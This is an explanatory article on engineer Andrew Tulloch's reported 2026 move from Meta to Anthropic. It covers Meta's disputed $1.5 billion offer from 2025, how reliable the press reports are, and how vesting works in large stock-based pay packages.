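# Andrew Tulloch's departure from Meta in September 2026

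## Who Andrew Tulloch is and what is known about his exit

Andrew Tulloch, an Australian engineer who specialises in training large AI models, told colleagues at Meta on Wednesday, September 9, 2026 that he was leaving the company after about eleven months. Meta had launched Muse, a personal AI agent that uses software and websites to carry out tasks for a person, the day before. On September 10, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was going to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models and one of Meta's main rivals in AI.

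Tulloch's departure made the news because of an offer he had once refused. In 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reportedly tried to recruit him with a package worth up to $1.5 billion, a figure Meta disputes. He declined, then joined some months later on terms that nobody has made public. By then he had become an example of how much AI companies would pay for a single researcher. TNW's September 10 news report, *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving*, raises the question of how long money alone can hold a lab together.

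### From Perth to Meta, twice

Tulloch grew up in Perth and studied mathematics at the University of Sydney, where, as The American Bazaar reported, he took first-class honours and the university medal. He then took a master's degree in mathematical statistics at Cambridge. IQ.wiki's *Andrew Tulloch*, a wiki biography that should be treated with caution, dates his time at Sydney to 2007–2011 and at Cambridge to 2013–2014. It also lists a first job at Goldman Sachs in Sydney, from late 2010 to early 2012, where he designed derivatives and looked for statistical trading strategies.

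He then spent 11 years at Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021. He left in 2023, so he would have started in 2012 and, if the wiki's dates are right, done the Cambridge degree partway through. At Facebook he worked on machine learning systems, the software and hardware that train and run models, and contributed to PyTorch, a free software library that much of the field uses to build neural networks. He became a distinguished engineer, which Startup Daily's *YEAH BUT NAH* describes as one of the company's most technical roles.

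In 2023 he moved to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and stayed a little over a year. His personal website, *Andrew Tulloch*, lists three OpenAI models that he helped train: GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3. The first two are general-purpose chat models, and the third is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and o3 in 2025, after Tulloch had left, but work on a large model starts long before its release.

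He then co-founded the AI startup Thinking Machines Lab in late 2024 with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, and others. The company built tools for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model for a particular use. It raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, according to Startup Daily.

Some coverage of his exit from Meta leaves out his time at OpenAI. Calcalist's *Meta loses its $1.5 billion AI recruit* says Tulloch left Meta in 2023 to co-found Thinking Machines Lab, which did not exist until 2024. Tulloch once introduced himself on the programmers' forum Hacker News as a member of technical staff at OpenAI and "formerly distinguished engineer at Facebook/Meta", which shows that he went to OpenAI after Meta. The omission would matter to anyone asking why Meta wanted him back, because at OpenAI he worked on some of the most capable models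 of their time.

Tulloch told the staff of Thinking Machines Lab on October 10, 2025 that he was leaving, and the Journal reported the next day that he was returning to Meta. A spokesperson for the startup confirmed the departure and, according to Reuters, cited "personal reasons". The spokesperson also called his work "foundational", The American Bazaar reported.

The second common mistake is to say that he returned for the package reportedly worth as much as $1.5 billion, which he had turned down. Calcalist's report opens with this claim, although it later says he rejected the package. The package he accepted in October 2025 could have been larger, smaller or structured quite differently, and Gizmodo's *Andrew Tulloch, Poster Child for Out-of-Control AI Spending, Reportedly Quits Meta* states that his actual pay is not known. Any estimate of what Meta "spent" on Tulloch that starts from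 $1.5 billion is therefore based on an offer he rejected.

At Meta, Tulloch joined TBD Lab, the small group that builds the company's most advanced models. News reports describe the lab as central to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's AI strategy. It is part of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the AI division Meta formed in mid-2025 under Alexandr Wang, who previously headed Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. Tulloch publicly described his job there as "working on superintelligence", the industry's term for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Reports of his exit add little about which parts of the models he built.

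### What people like Tulloch do

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to predict what comes next in a text. Training sets those numbers. The computer makes a prediction, compares it with the text that really followed, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It does this over trillions of words. Engineers call this first stage pre-training, and it takes a great deal of computing power. In Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic describes its pre-training team as responsible for the massive runs that give Claude its core knowledge and capabilities. Later stages shape how the model behaves. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the model attempts problems and a scoring system rewards the successful attempts. Much of the skill of a model like o3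 comes from that stage.

The arithmetic in each step is simple, but the size of the model makes training difficult. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is too big to train on a single chip, so engineers divide the model and the data among many thousands of chips, which must exchange results constantly. One slow chip or faulty cable can hold up all the others. Chips break during a run that lasts weeks or months, and the system has to detect and drop the broken part, then resume from a saved copy without corrupting what the model has learned. Sometimes the prediction error jumps, a sign that the learning itself has gone wrong, and somebody has to decide whether to wait, return to the previous day's copy, or change a setting.

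Engineers do trial runs on small models first. These predict a good deal about large runs, but some faults appear only at full size, and a full-size run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, too much to repeat casually. Experience is therefore valuable, and few people have it because only a handful of companies own enough chips. Each of them carries out few runs at the largest scale and keeps many of the details secret. A talented graduate can learn the mathematics from textbooks and published papers but can practise at that scale only inside one of those companies. TNW likewise notes that a small group of people have trained frontier models, and that each one who moves takes that experience to a rival.

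Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, is a separate craft from training it. The model produces its answer one fragment of a word at a time, and each fragment requires a new pass through the parameters. A company with hundreds of millions of users does this around the clock, so it saves on every request if an engineer finds a way to serve the same answers with a tenth fewer chips. Training also uses inference when a model learns by attempting problems, because the model has to generate those attempts. IQ.wiki credits Tulloch with skills in both training pipelines and inference systems.

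### September 8 to 10, 2026

Meta launched Muse on Tuesday, September 8, and Tulloch told colleagues the next day that he was leaving. Semafor published the story that Wednesday at 5:29 p.m. New York time. In *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, its technology editor, Reed Albergotti (2026), cited one person briefed on the matter and wrote that Tulloch had been delaying his departure until Meta had successfully launched Muse and the new models that came with it. Albergotti did not know why Tulloch was leaving. Semafor could not reach Tulloch or determine whether he planned to continue AI research elsewhere, according to the Free Press Journal's *Top-Paid Meta AI Researcher Andrew Tulloch Exits Company*.

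The Wall Street Journal published its own version within about three hours. A Chinese-language summary of it, 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), appeared on the news portal Phoenix at 8:17 a.m. Beijing time on September 10, or 8:17 p.m. Wednesday in New York. In this first version, the Journal cited people familiar with the matter and reported that Tulloch had told colleagues that day that he was leaving, but not where he was going next. He did not respond to a request for comment, and Meta declined to comment.

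On Thursday, September 10, the Journal's Erin Woo and Meghan Bobrowsky reported that Tulloch was going to Anthropic, also citing people familiar with the situation. TNW dates the Journal's coverage to Thursday, which is correct for the Anthropic news but a day late for the news of his departure. Neither Meta nor Anthropic had confirmed the move that day. TNW had not verified it independently and noted that Tulloch's website still listed him at TBD Lab.

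Tulloch announced his exit on September 9, but none of these accounts gives his last day at Meta. He may have stayed on the payroll after the announcement.

### How far to trust the reports

Tulloch was almost certainly leaving. He told a group of colleagues, so many people could have confirmed it, and two newsrooms reported it within hours of each other. Meta declined to comment. That often means nothing, but Meta had publicly disputed an earlier report about Tulloch. In 2025, its spokesperson Andy Stone called a report on the size of the company's offer to him "inaccurate and ridiculous".

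Albergotti also reported that Tulloch put off leaving until Muse was out, but this detail is less well supported. It comes from one person "briefed on the matter", who may well have heard about the decision without taking part in it. Such a person could know that Tulloch had delayed his exit, but it would be harder to know why. The dates fit the account, but they would also fit if he had happened to resign that week. Gizmodo wrote that Tulloch reportedly timed his departure for the day after the release, which goes slightly further than what Albergotti wrote.

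There is less evidence for Tulloch's move to Anthropic than for his departure from Meta. According to the Journal, he did not tell colleagues on Wednesday where he was going, so its sources on Thursday must have learned this some other way. They could have been, for example, friends, people at Anthropic, or colleagues he spoke to later. The Journal's description, "people familiar with the situation", fits any of these, though it implies more than one person. The Journal had also been right about Tulloch before. In October 2025 it reported that he was joining Meta, and although Meta did not respond when Reuters asked, his own website later confirmed the report.

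The other articles add almost nothing to this, because TNW, Gizmodo, Calcalist and the rest worked largely from Semafor and the Journal. Their reports of the Anthropic move therefore probably rest on the same few unnamed people. The website is weak evidence to the contrary, since hardly anyone updates a personal page the day after giving notice.

By early December 2026, no public confirmation from Tulloch, Anthropic or Meta had been found. That means little, because an update to his website or his name on a research paper would settle the question but might not make the news. It is fair to say that Tulloch has left or is leaving Meta and has reportedly gone to Anthropic.

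There is also a more specific claim that Tulloch's job at Anthropic would be in inference and performance, which means making models train and run efficiently. InternetUA's *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian report of September 11, describes the work as optimising training and improving how models handle users' requests. The article credits another Ukrainian site, itechua.com, for the story as a whole but cites no person, document or company statement for the role. The claim is plausible because it matches what Tulloch has done for most of his career, but it should be treated with caution because anyone could have guessed it from his biography. The article also says he had returned to Meta only "a few months" before, when he had returned eleven months before.

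### His reasons

Tulloch has not publicly given a reason for leaving Meta, and neither Semafor nor the Journal reported one. In October 2025, a Thinking Machines Lab spokesperson attributed his earlier exit from that company to "personal reasons."

The known facts rule out few explanations for Tulloch's departure. If Albergotti's source is right about the delay, Tulloch had decided to leave before September 8, so the public's reception of Muse cannot have been the reason. He may have waited for the launch because he had promised his team he would, or because his contract gave him an incentive to stay. Pay at Anthropic is another possible reason for the move. TNW, which had reported in August that Anthropic pays the highest salaries in the industry, repeated the point in its article on Tulloch. High salaries would help explain how Anthropic could afford him, but they don't show what he wanted,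 and nobody has reported what Anthropic offered.

Several outlets reported Tulloch's departure together with that of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who quit the same week, on Tuesday, September 8, the day of the Muse launch. Coxon explained the resignation in a public message that Calcalist quoted (misspelling the name as "Cookson"), warning that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Self-improving AI is AI that does the work of building better AI. According to 凤凰网's summary, Coxon feared that Anthropic and its competitors were hurrying to build a technology that people might eventually be unable to control.

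Nothing in the reporting suggests that Tulloch shared Coxon's motive for leaving, although Gizmodo mentioned Coxon's exit directly after noting that nobody knew why Tulloch was leaving. Coxon had just quit Anthropic and objected to what the leading labs, including Anthropic, were doing. Tulloch was leaving Meta and, if the Journal is right, was about to join Anthropic. That move would not show that he thinks the danger is small or that he prefers Anthropic's approach to safety, and he has said nothing in public about either.

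## Meta's pursuit of Tulloch in 2025

### Why Meta was hiring

Meta recruited heavily in 2025 because its own models had disappointed. That spring it released Llama 4, the newest of its open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Chandni Shah of Reuters later wrote that Meta's lavish pay offers followed the "underwhelming performance" of Llama 4. Meta could afford the hardware to catch up, and it planned to spend up to $72 billion on data centres that year, according to The American Bazaar. But it was short of people who had trained better models, most of whom worked for its competitors.

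In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, Entrepreneur reported, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, then 28, joined Meta to run its AI work. Wang had become a billionaire by supplying contractors around the world to label training data. A June report in Fortune (2025) compared the deal with earlier ones in which Microsoft, Amazon and Google took the leading people and some of the technology from the startups Inflection, Adept AI and Character AI. None of these deals was formally an acquisition, so antitrust regulators would find them harder to block.

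But Wang's business was data, and Meta still needed researchers. Zuckerberg contacted many of them himself. Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal that Meta had approached more than 100 OpenAI employees by the start of August and hired at least ten. Four of them signed on a single Friday in June, according to Fortune (2025). One of the four, Shengjia Zhao, became the leader of Meta's superintelligence team a month later. According to the American Bazaar, Meta hired more than 50 specialists that summer from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Apple, Anthropic and xAI.

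Meta had much less success recruiting from Anthropic. Jin and Hagey counted at least two hires, both of whom had previously worked at Meta for years, and noted that Anthropic's seven co-founders had all stayed at Anthropic.

The reported pay was far outside the normal range. Erik Meijer, a former senior director of engineering at Meta, told Fortune (2025) that the big AI employers watch one another's pay closely and on average end up with very similar figures. He added that Meta also gives some people extra shares so that money is not a reason to leave. The offers of that summer were on another scale:

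- Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on large language models, reportedly received a package worth more than $200 million, according to Fortune (2025). Another article, *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, credits the $200 million figure to Bloomberg and says that it covers several years and exceeds Apple's pay scale for everyone except chief executive Tim Cook.
- Wired reported packages of up to $300 million over four years. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called such statements false and said that people had "misrepresented" the company's pay "all over the place".
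- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered his employees bonuses of $100 million. Altman had an obvious interest in making a rival look desperate, and other reports disputed that the offers included signing bonuses, though they agreed that the sums were large.

Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that the company was hiring for a small number of leadership roles and that "those people do command a premium". That probably describes most of these cases, but the offer to Tulloch, as the Journal described it, was several times larger. Spread evenly, the offer of $1.5 billion over six years would be $250 million a year, compared with $75 million a year for a package of $300 million over four years.

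### Thinking Machines Lab in 2025

Mira Murati left OpenAI in September 2024 after six years. By January 2025, according to Contrary Research, she had recruited five co-founders who had all worked at OpenAI. John Schulman had co-founded OpenAI and helped to design ChatGPT. Barret Zoph had been a vice-president for post-training, the stage in which developers teach a trained model how to respond to people, and Lilian Weng had been a vice-president for safety research. Tulloch and Luke Metz had been senior technical staff who worked on infrastructure for large training runs and on systems for evaluating models.

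Murati announced the company in February, and more than 20 OpenAI colleagues followed her. By the summer it had roughly 50 employees. Even the senior researchers had the title "Member of Technical Staff", as was also the custom at OpenAI. Tulloch held that title at both companies, but it indicates little about his rank at either.

In June, Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported that the small company had raised close to $2 billion at a $10 billion valuation. The company confirmed the round in July and gave its valuation as $12 billion. The two figures probably describe the same price, since Bloomberg's excluded the new $2 billion, although SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines, led by former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati, raises $2B* (2025) wrote that the valuation had "shot up" from the $10 billion under discussion earlier.

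The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and other investors included the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. It was the largest seed round (a startup's first substantial outside funding) on record, according to Hinchliffe (2025), in *Mira Murati’s record-breaking $2 billion seed round made the impossible possible*. The company had no revenue or product at the time, according to DealStreetAsia's *No revenue, no product but AI startup Thinking Machines valued at $12b*. Jin and Hagey wrote that even some of its investors did not know exactly what Murati was building.

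Investors were paying mainly for the staff. A valuation of $12 billion is about $240 million per employee, which makes Meta's reported offers slightly easier to understand. Anyone hiring a co-founder had to compete with the value of their shares as well as their salary. Nobody has published the size of Tulloch's stake.

Thinking Machines Lab released its first product, Tinker, on October 1, 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines launches Tinker language model fine-tuning service* (2025) describes it as a cloud service for fine-tuning. A developer chooses an open-weight model and a task, such as spotting fraudulent transactions, and the company runs the training on its own systems. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker, an API for fine-tuning* notes that the models available at launch included Meta's Llama.

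### The bid and the offer

According to Jin and Hagey, Zuckerberg contacted Murati some months before August 2025 and offered to buy Thinking Machines Lab, but she declined. They also wrote that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had turned down Zuckerberg's offer for his company, Safe Superintelligence. Reuters' *Meta Held Talks To Buy Thinking Machines, Perplexity, And Safe Superintelligence* (2025) summarizes a June 20 report by The Verge that Meta had held talks to buy the three AI startups. The Verge's report came about six weeks before Jin and Hagey's, and both may have relied on some of the same people.

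Stone told the Journal that Meta "is not interested in acquiring" the startup. This leaves open whether Meta had tried earlier, since it could have made an offer in the spring, been refused, and lost interest by August. It also leaves open a deal like the one with Scale AI, in which Meta bought less than half of the company, though the Journal did write that Zuckerberg offered to buy the startup.

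Later articles added a price. Gulf News' *Who is Andrew Tulloch?* refers to a failed $1 billion acquisition attempt, and The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) also says that Murati rejected a reported $1 billion. The Journal's August report gives no price for the company, but its headline includes "$1 Billion Job Offer", and somebody may have mistaken the offer to Tulloch for the offer to Murati. The figure is also implausibly low. SiliconANGLE reported that the startup had been in talks with investors since April, originally at a valuation of $10 billion, ten times the supposed bid.

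Jin and Hagey wrote that in the weeks after Murati refused, Zuckerberg approached more than a dozen of her staff, about a quarter of the company. Wired had already reported that several people at the startup received offers ranging from $200 million to more than $1 billion, paid over a number of years, and that none of them accepted. Stone replied on Threads that Meta had made offers "only to a handful of people" there and that "while there was one sizeable offer, the details are off", as quoted in TechRepublic's *Meta's Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025).

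Stone's "handful" is consistent with the Journal's dozen, because Zuckerberg could have sounded out many people and made formal offers to a few. But Stone's statement contradicts Wired's account that several people had offers of at least $200 million. Stone acknowledged that Meta was recruiting at Thinking Machines Lab and singled out one offer for its size. He did not name the recipient, but the Journal identified Tulloch as Zuckerberg's main target.

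Zuckerberg and Wang both repeatedly messaged Tulloch to ask him to join Meta. He had first worked on machine learning at Facebook for 18 months, then left for his degree at Cambridge and returned to join the company's AI research group in California. Mike Vernal, a former Facebook executive who had overlapped with him at the company, told the Journal that people knew Tulloch as "an extreme genius".

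OpenAI had tried to hire Tulloch as early as 2016. Greg Brockman, its president, wrote to Elon Musk that February that Tulloch was making $800,000 a year at Facebook and was close to accepting, but was "concerned about taking such a large paycut". OpenAI was offering new recruits a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus, together less than half of what Tulloch earned. He stayed at Facebook and joined OpenAI seven years later.

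Jin and Hagey reported in the Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, that Meta's 2025 offer was worth about $1 billion and could have reached $1.5 billion, spread over six years or more. The higher figure assumed top bonuses and "extraordinary stock performance". Stone called the description "inaccurate and ridiculous" and said that any pay package depends on the share price rising. He used the same phrase in a statement to Axios, which reported in *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) that Meta disputed the figure.

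Stone gave no figure, and the Journal's article had already partly covered his one specific objection, since Jin and Hagey had said that the $1.5 billion depended on the stock. He may have been making the stronger claim that even the first billion was a projection and that Meta would guarantee much less. Such a package would still be a "sizeable offer", and someone who had seen only its projected value could honestly describe it as a billion dollars. How much the two accounts differ therefore depends on how the offer was calculated.

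Tulloch refused, and at that point none of his colleagues had left for Meta either. His reasons are unknown. Fortune (2025) contacted him and several others who had reportedly turned down very large packages, but none would talk. Jin and Hagey learned why some OpenAI researchers had said no. They thought OpenAI was closest to artificial general intelligence, an AI better than people at most tasks, and they preferred a smaller company. They also did not want their work to end up in a product that depended mainly on advertising. The first reason applied only to OpenAI, but the other two could have kept Tulloch at Thinking Machines Lab. If they did, something outweighed them within a few months.

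### October 2025

Tulloch told the startup's staff on Friday, October 10 that he was leaving, in a message that nobody has published. The next day, *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder departs for Meta* (Hagey and Bobrowsky, 2025) reported his move to Meta. The startup's spokeswoman gave only "personal reasons" for his exit, thanked him for what he had helped to build, and said that the company was committed to finishing it. Employers often use "personal reasons" when they or the employee would rather not explain, so the phrase could refer to his family, a disagreement about research or a better offer.

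Tulloch left nine days after the launch of Tinker, and he later left Meta the day after it launched Muse. Albergotti's source said that Tulloch had delayed leaving Meta until Muse was out. The earlier exit makes this somewhat easier to believe, although two cases are weak evidence of a pattern and many engineers wait for a release before they resign.

Fortune reported in late August that Meta had announced a hiring freeze in its AI division, and Hagey and Bobrowsky wrote in October that the company had wound down its hiring spree and turned to organising the teams it had assembled. Zuckerberg was evidently still willing to hire Tulloch. According to 凤凰网's summary of the Journal's September 2026 report, people saw his arrival as a major victory for Meta and the end of that summer's fight over talent.

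Tulloch may have given up a lot by leaving Thinking Machines Lab. According to Fortune (2026), Bloomberg reported late in 2025 that the company was discussing new funding at a valuation of $50 billion, about four times the July figure. It is unclear whether those talks had begun when he resigned or how many of his shares he was able to keep.

In October 2025, NewsNation's *Meta hires AI researcher after earlier $1.5B offer was rejected, disputed* cautioned that many outlets were linking Tulloch's new job to the earlier offer, although his actual terms were not public. Calcalist's *The $1.5 billion engineer* still attached the figure to him in its headline that month, and by April 2026 The Next Web was writing that he had "reportedly received" the package, which he had refused.

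The claim that he settled for less than the original offer is no better supported. It can't be traced to a document or to anyone who saw the contract, though it sounds plausible because Meta had slowed its hiring by then. NewsNation described the terms as undisclosed in October 2025, and according to 凤凰网, the Journal did the same eleven months later. Albergotti called Tulloch one of the highest-paid employees in the technology industry but gave no amount. His pay was therefore probably very large, but nothing published shows whether it was above or below the offer he had refused.

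### What would settle the disputes

The size of the 2025 offer is the easiest question to answer in principle. If Meta made a written offer, it would have the document or at least a draft, showing the salary, the number of shares, any guaranteed cash, and the conditions for the bonuses. With those figures, anyone could work out what share price would bring the total to $1 billion or $1.5 billion, and judge whether Stone's "ridiculous" was fair or an exaggeration. If Zuckerberg made the offer only in conversation or by text message, any messages would be the best evidence, and each side might honestly remember a different number.

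A letter of intent, or the minutes of a Thinking Machines Lab board meeting that discussed a bid, would show whether Zuckerberg named a price and whether he wanted the whole company or a stake like Meta's in Scale AI. An informal question to Murati over the phone might have left no written record. In that case, the Journal could reasonably call it an offer to buy the company while Meta said it had never made one.

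The terms Tulloch accepted in October 2025 would be in his employment contract and the accompanying share grants. Meta's public filings are unlikely to disclose them, because American companies have to publish individual pay only for directors and a few top executives, and Tulloch was not one of them. A lawsuit might make the terms public, as Musk's case against OpenAI did with many of that company's early emails, but no comparable case has released Meta's documents on Tulloch.

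## How a $1.5 billion pay offer works

The closest public guides to Tulloch's contract with Meta are the company's securities filings, which list its top executives' pay, and press reports about the researchers it recruited in 2025. Both describe pay that is mostly stock, which people receive over several years and only while they work at Meta. Someone can therefore accept a package worth hundreds of millions of dollars on paper and leave within a year with a small part of it.

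### The parts of a package

Salary is the least important part of such an offer. Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), a document for shareholders to read before their annual meeting, lists a 2025 salary of $1 million for Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer. Over six years, a salary of that size would add $6 million to a $1.5 billion offer.

Executives also get an annual cash bonus. Meta multiplies the salary by a target percentage, which it raised from 75% to 200% in 2025, and then by a company performance score. A board committee sets the score at its discretion. It chose 115% for 2025, so Bosworth received about $2.3 million. The "top bonuses" in the Journal's account of Tulloch's offer would have had to be far larger than this to affect the total much. If they weren't, nearly all of the gap between $1 billion and $1.5 billion came from the share price.

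A signing bonus is cash for joining. Bloomberg reported that recruits to Meta Superintelligence Labs got a salary, a signing bonus and shares, with shares the largest part (quoted in 9to5Mac's *Meta offered Apple’s head of foundation models more than $200M*). The bonus could be higher for someone who gave up valuable startup shares, as Tulloch may have done when he left Thinking Machines Lab.

Employers typically pay a signing bonus upfront and can demand it back if the employee leaves before an agreed date, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025). Suppose a hypothetical researcher receives a $50 million bonus, must stay two years to keep all of it, and leaves after eleven months. If the contract reduces the repayment by an equal amount each month, the researcher owes 13/24 of the bonus, or about $27 million. If it requires full repayment for leaving early, the researcher owes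 $50 million.

California has since restricted such clauses. According to the law firm Pillsbury, employers must now put the repayment terms in a separate agreement, reduce the debt in proportion to the time worked, limit the period to two years and charge no interest. But the law covers only agreements made on or after January 1, 2026, and Tulloch joined Meta in October 2025.

The largest part of the package is usually restricted stock units. Each unit is a promise of one company share, which vests, or becomes the employee's own, on a scheduled date if he or she still works there. Meta chooses a dollar value for the award and divides it by a recent average share price to get the number of units. In March 2025, it awarded Bosworth $22 million in units at $701.32 a share, or 31,370 units.

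After that, the number of units stays fixed and their value moves with the share price. Units Meta granted in the first quarter of 2026 had an average value of $599.20 each. At that price, Bosworth's entire 2025 award would be worth $18.8 million, about 15% less than the figure Meta started from.

Bosworth's units vest over four years, a sixteenth each quarter. The first sixteenth vested on May 15, 2025, less than two months after the award, so there was no one-year waiting period. In 2026 Meta disclosed an award to another insider that vests a twelfth first and then a sixteenth each quarter. A twelfth is four months' worth of a four-year award, so Meta probably counted from the month this person joined.

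Some awards pay only if the share price rises. A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed "exercise price", and is worthless if the market price stays below it. Bloomberg's *Meta Offers Top Execs Stock Options for First Time Since IPO* (2026) reports that Meta gave its top executives options in March 2026 for the first time since it went public in 2012. *Meta's New Executive Pay Plan Ties Nearly $1 Billion to Stock Performance*, by Chen and Yu, lists 653,865 options for each of four executives, at exercise prices from $1,116 to $3,727. Even the lowest exercise price was nearly twice Meta's share price at the time.

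### Terms for special hires

Reports describe unusual terms for the researchers Meta pursued in 2025, but they differ on whether payment was slow or fast. According to a TipRanks summary, Bloomberg's sources said that much of the money depended on performance targets and years of service, and that people might not receive all of it if they left early or the stock did badly. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* adds that the stock could take longer than the usual four years to vest. Tulloch's reported offer, which covered six years or more, fits that description.

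OODA Loop's *Here’s What Mark Zuckerberg Is Offering Top AI Talent* describes four-year offers, reported by Wired and disputed by Meta, that included more than $100 million in the first year, with that year's stock vesting immediately. According to Axios, the New York Times reported similar proportions for Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher: $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million in the first. Kahn and Goldman (2026) wrote in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that Meta and Google had offered AI researchers faster vesting, which let them turn stock into cash "sometimes within months".

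Both descriptions could be right, since a company can pay a large sum early and hold back the rest for years. The early money helps persuade people to leave a good job, and the later money gives them a reason to stay. But nobody has published any of these contracts, and the ordinary quarterly schedule in the filings may not have applied to Tulloch.

Tulloch's offer could also have included options or something like them. Stone said that any package is "predicated on a stock rising", according to the Journal, as quoted by Boss Hunting. That is literally true of options but not of restricted stock units, which keep most of their value if the price falls slightly. Stone may have been speaking loosely, or the offer may have included awards that paid nothing unless the stock rose, months before Meta gave such awards to its executives.

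Meta issued the March 2026 options, which covered 19 million shares, to "certain of our executives and employees". The four executives listed by Chen and Yu received options on only about 2.6 million of those shares. A Meta spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was offering the options to executive officers and other senior leaders responsible for its most important strategic bets. Meta has not named most of the recipients, and nothing shows whether Tulloch was among them.

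### From $600 million to $1.41 billion

This invented example, which uses no figures from Tulloch's offer, shows how much the "extraordinary stock performance" behind the Journal's $1.5 billion figure can add to a package. A company awards a researcher shares worth $600 million at the time, and one-sixth of the shares vest at the end of each year for six years.

| End of year | Value if the share price stays flat | Value if it rises 25% a year |
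|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $125 million |
| 2 | $100 million | $156 million |
| 3 | $100 million | $195 million |
| 4 | $100 million | $244 million |
| 5 | $100 million | $305 million |
| 6 | $100 million | $381 million |
| Total (before rounding) | $600 million | $1,407 million |

The researcher gets the same number of shares in both columns. A cash bonus of $15 million a year would bring the right-hand total to about $1.5 billion. But growth of 25% a year for six years multiplies a share price by 3.8. Meta had a market value of about $1.5 trillion in May 2026, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc (META) 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026), and the same growth would take it to $5.7 trillion. Its shareholders had lost 5.6% over the previous twelve months. If the price in the example fell by that much every year, the researcher would receive about $493 million.

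The company in the example gives the researcher $600 million of stock, on condition that he or she stays. The other $810 million is forecast growth in the value of that stock, which the company does not promise. An investor who bought $600 million of its shares on the day of the award and sold a sixth of them each year would collect the same $1.41 billion if the shares grew as forecast.

The value of Meta's 2026 executive awards also depends heavily on its share price. Chen and Yu put Bosworth's possible payout at $921 million, with $296 million from 79,324 stock units and $626 million from options. To reach that total, the share price would have to rise to $3,727 within five years, about six times its level at the time. At $599.20 a share, the units would be worth $47.5 million and the options would expire worthless. Allwork.Space reported that a Meta spokesperson said the packages "will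 not be realized unless Meta achieves massive future success".

Options have some value even before the share price rises, because it might rise later. At the end of March, Meta had $495 million of expense left to record for all 19 million options, or about $26 each. On that basis, Bosworth's options were worth roughly $17 million. A headline writer could therefore report the same award as $921 million, using the best outcome, or as about $65 million, using an estimate of its value on the day.

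### Leaving after eleven months

If the researcher in the invented example leaves after eleven months, none of the stock in the table has vested. If the $600 million vested in equal quarterly instalments instead, there would be 24 instalments of $25 million. Three would have vested by then, so at a flat share price the researcher would keep $75 million and give up $525 million. Some contracts also set a minimum of one year before any stock vests. Under such a contract, the researcher would leave with no stock, one month before the first $100 million was due to vest.

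Faster payment at the start would reduce the loss. Deitke could reportedly receive up to two-fifths of his package in the first year. If two-fifths of the $600 million vested in equal quarterly instalments over the first year, the researcher would receive $180 million from three instalments and give up the other $420 million.

People who leave Meta normally lose their unvested stock. The proxy statement lists 2025 pay of about $17.5 million for John Hegeman, then chief revenue officer, including a four-year stock award. Meta cancelled his unvested stock units when he left. In the first three months of 2026, Meta employees forfeited about 4.9 million units, which were worth $2.4 billion when granted.

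Tulloch's actual terms are not public, and neither is what he kept or gave up by leaving. Meta's executive awards vest in the middle of February, May, August and November. If his awards followed the same calendar, he told colleagues he was leaving about three and a half weeks after one vesting date and two months before the next.

If his contract had a one-year minimum, leaving in September would be odd, because he would have reached it in October. Perhaps it had no minimum, or he stayed on the payroll until the anniversary. He may also have expected his next employer to cover the loss, or decided the money was not worth another month.

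### How a rival replaces unvested stock

Vesting makes it expensive to leave, but a rival can cover the loss. To hire the researcher in the example, it can offer $525 million of its own stock to replace the $525 million left behind. This takes little cash because the rival can issue new shares, although its existing shareholders then own a slightly smaller part of the company. The replacement stock normally vests over several years too, so the researcher has just as much to lose by leaving the new job.

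Meta itself used this method in 2025. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, Meta's offers included compensation for stock that recruits forfeited at their previous companies. Bloomberg described larger signing bonuses for people leaving startups, which served the same purpose in cash.

The cost to the rival depends on the old employer's share price. If the price in the example doubled, the 21 unvested instalments would be worth $1.05 billion and the researcher would be much harder to hire away. If it halved, they would be worth $262.5 million. The amount left to vest also shrinks with every vesting date. Meta therefore gives its employees new stock awards each year. For executives, it considers how much stock they have left to vest, to "maximize the long-term retentive power" of the new units.

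A rival may not have to match the full amount. Someone who expects the new company's shares to grow faster might accept fewer shares, and someone who is unhappy might accept a loss. Vesting gives people a good reason not to quit over a bad month or a slightly higher salary elsewhere. It is much less effective when a wealthy competitor wants one particular person, and it doesn't ensure that people work well while they wait for the next instalment.

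### Listed and private shares

Stock in two companies can be hard to compare even when the dollar figures match. Meta's shares trade on an exchange, so its employees know what each vested share is worth and can usually sell it soon after it vests. Anthropic's shares were not yet publicly traded when Tulloch reportedly chose to go there. According to *Anthropic IPO & Cap Table* (Negi, 2026), the company announced on June 1, 2026 that it had confidentially filed to go public, and it listed on November 19.

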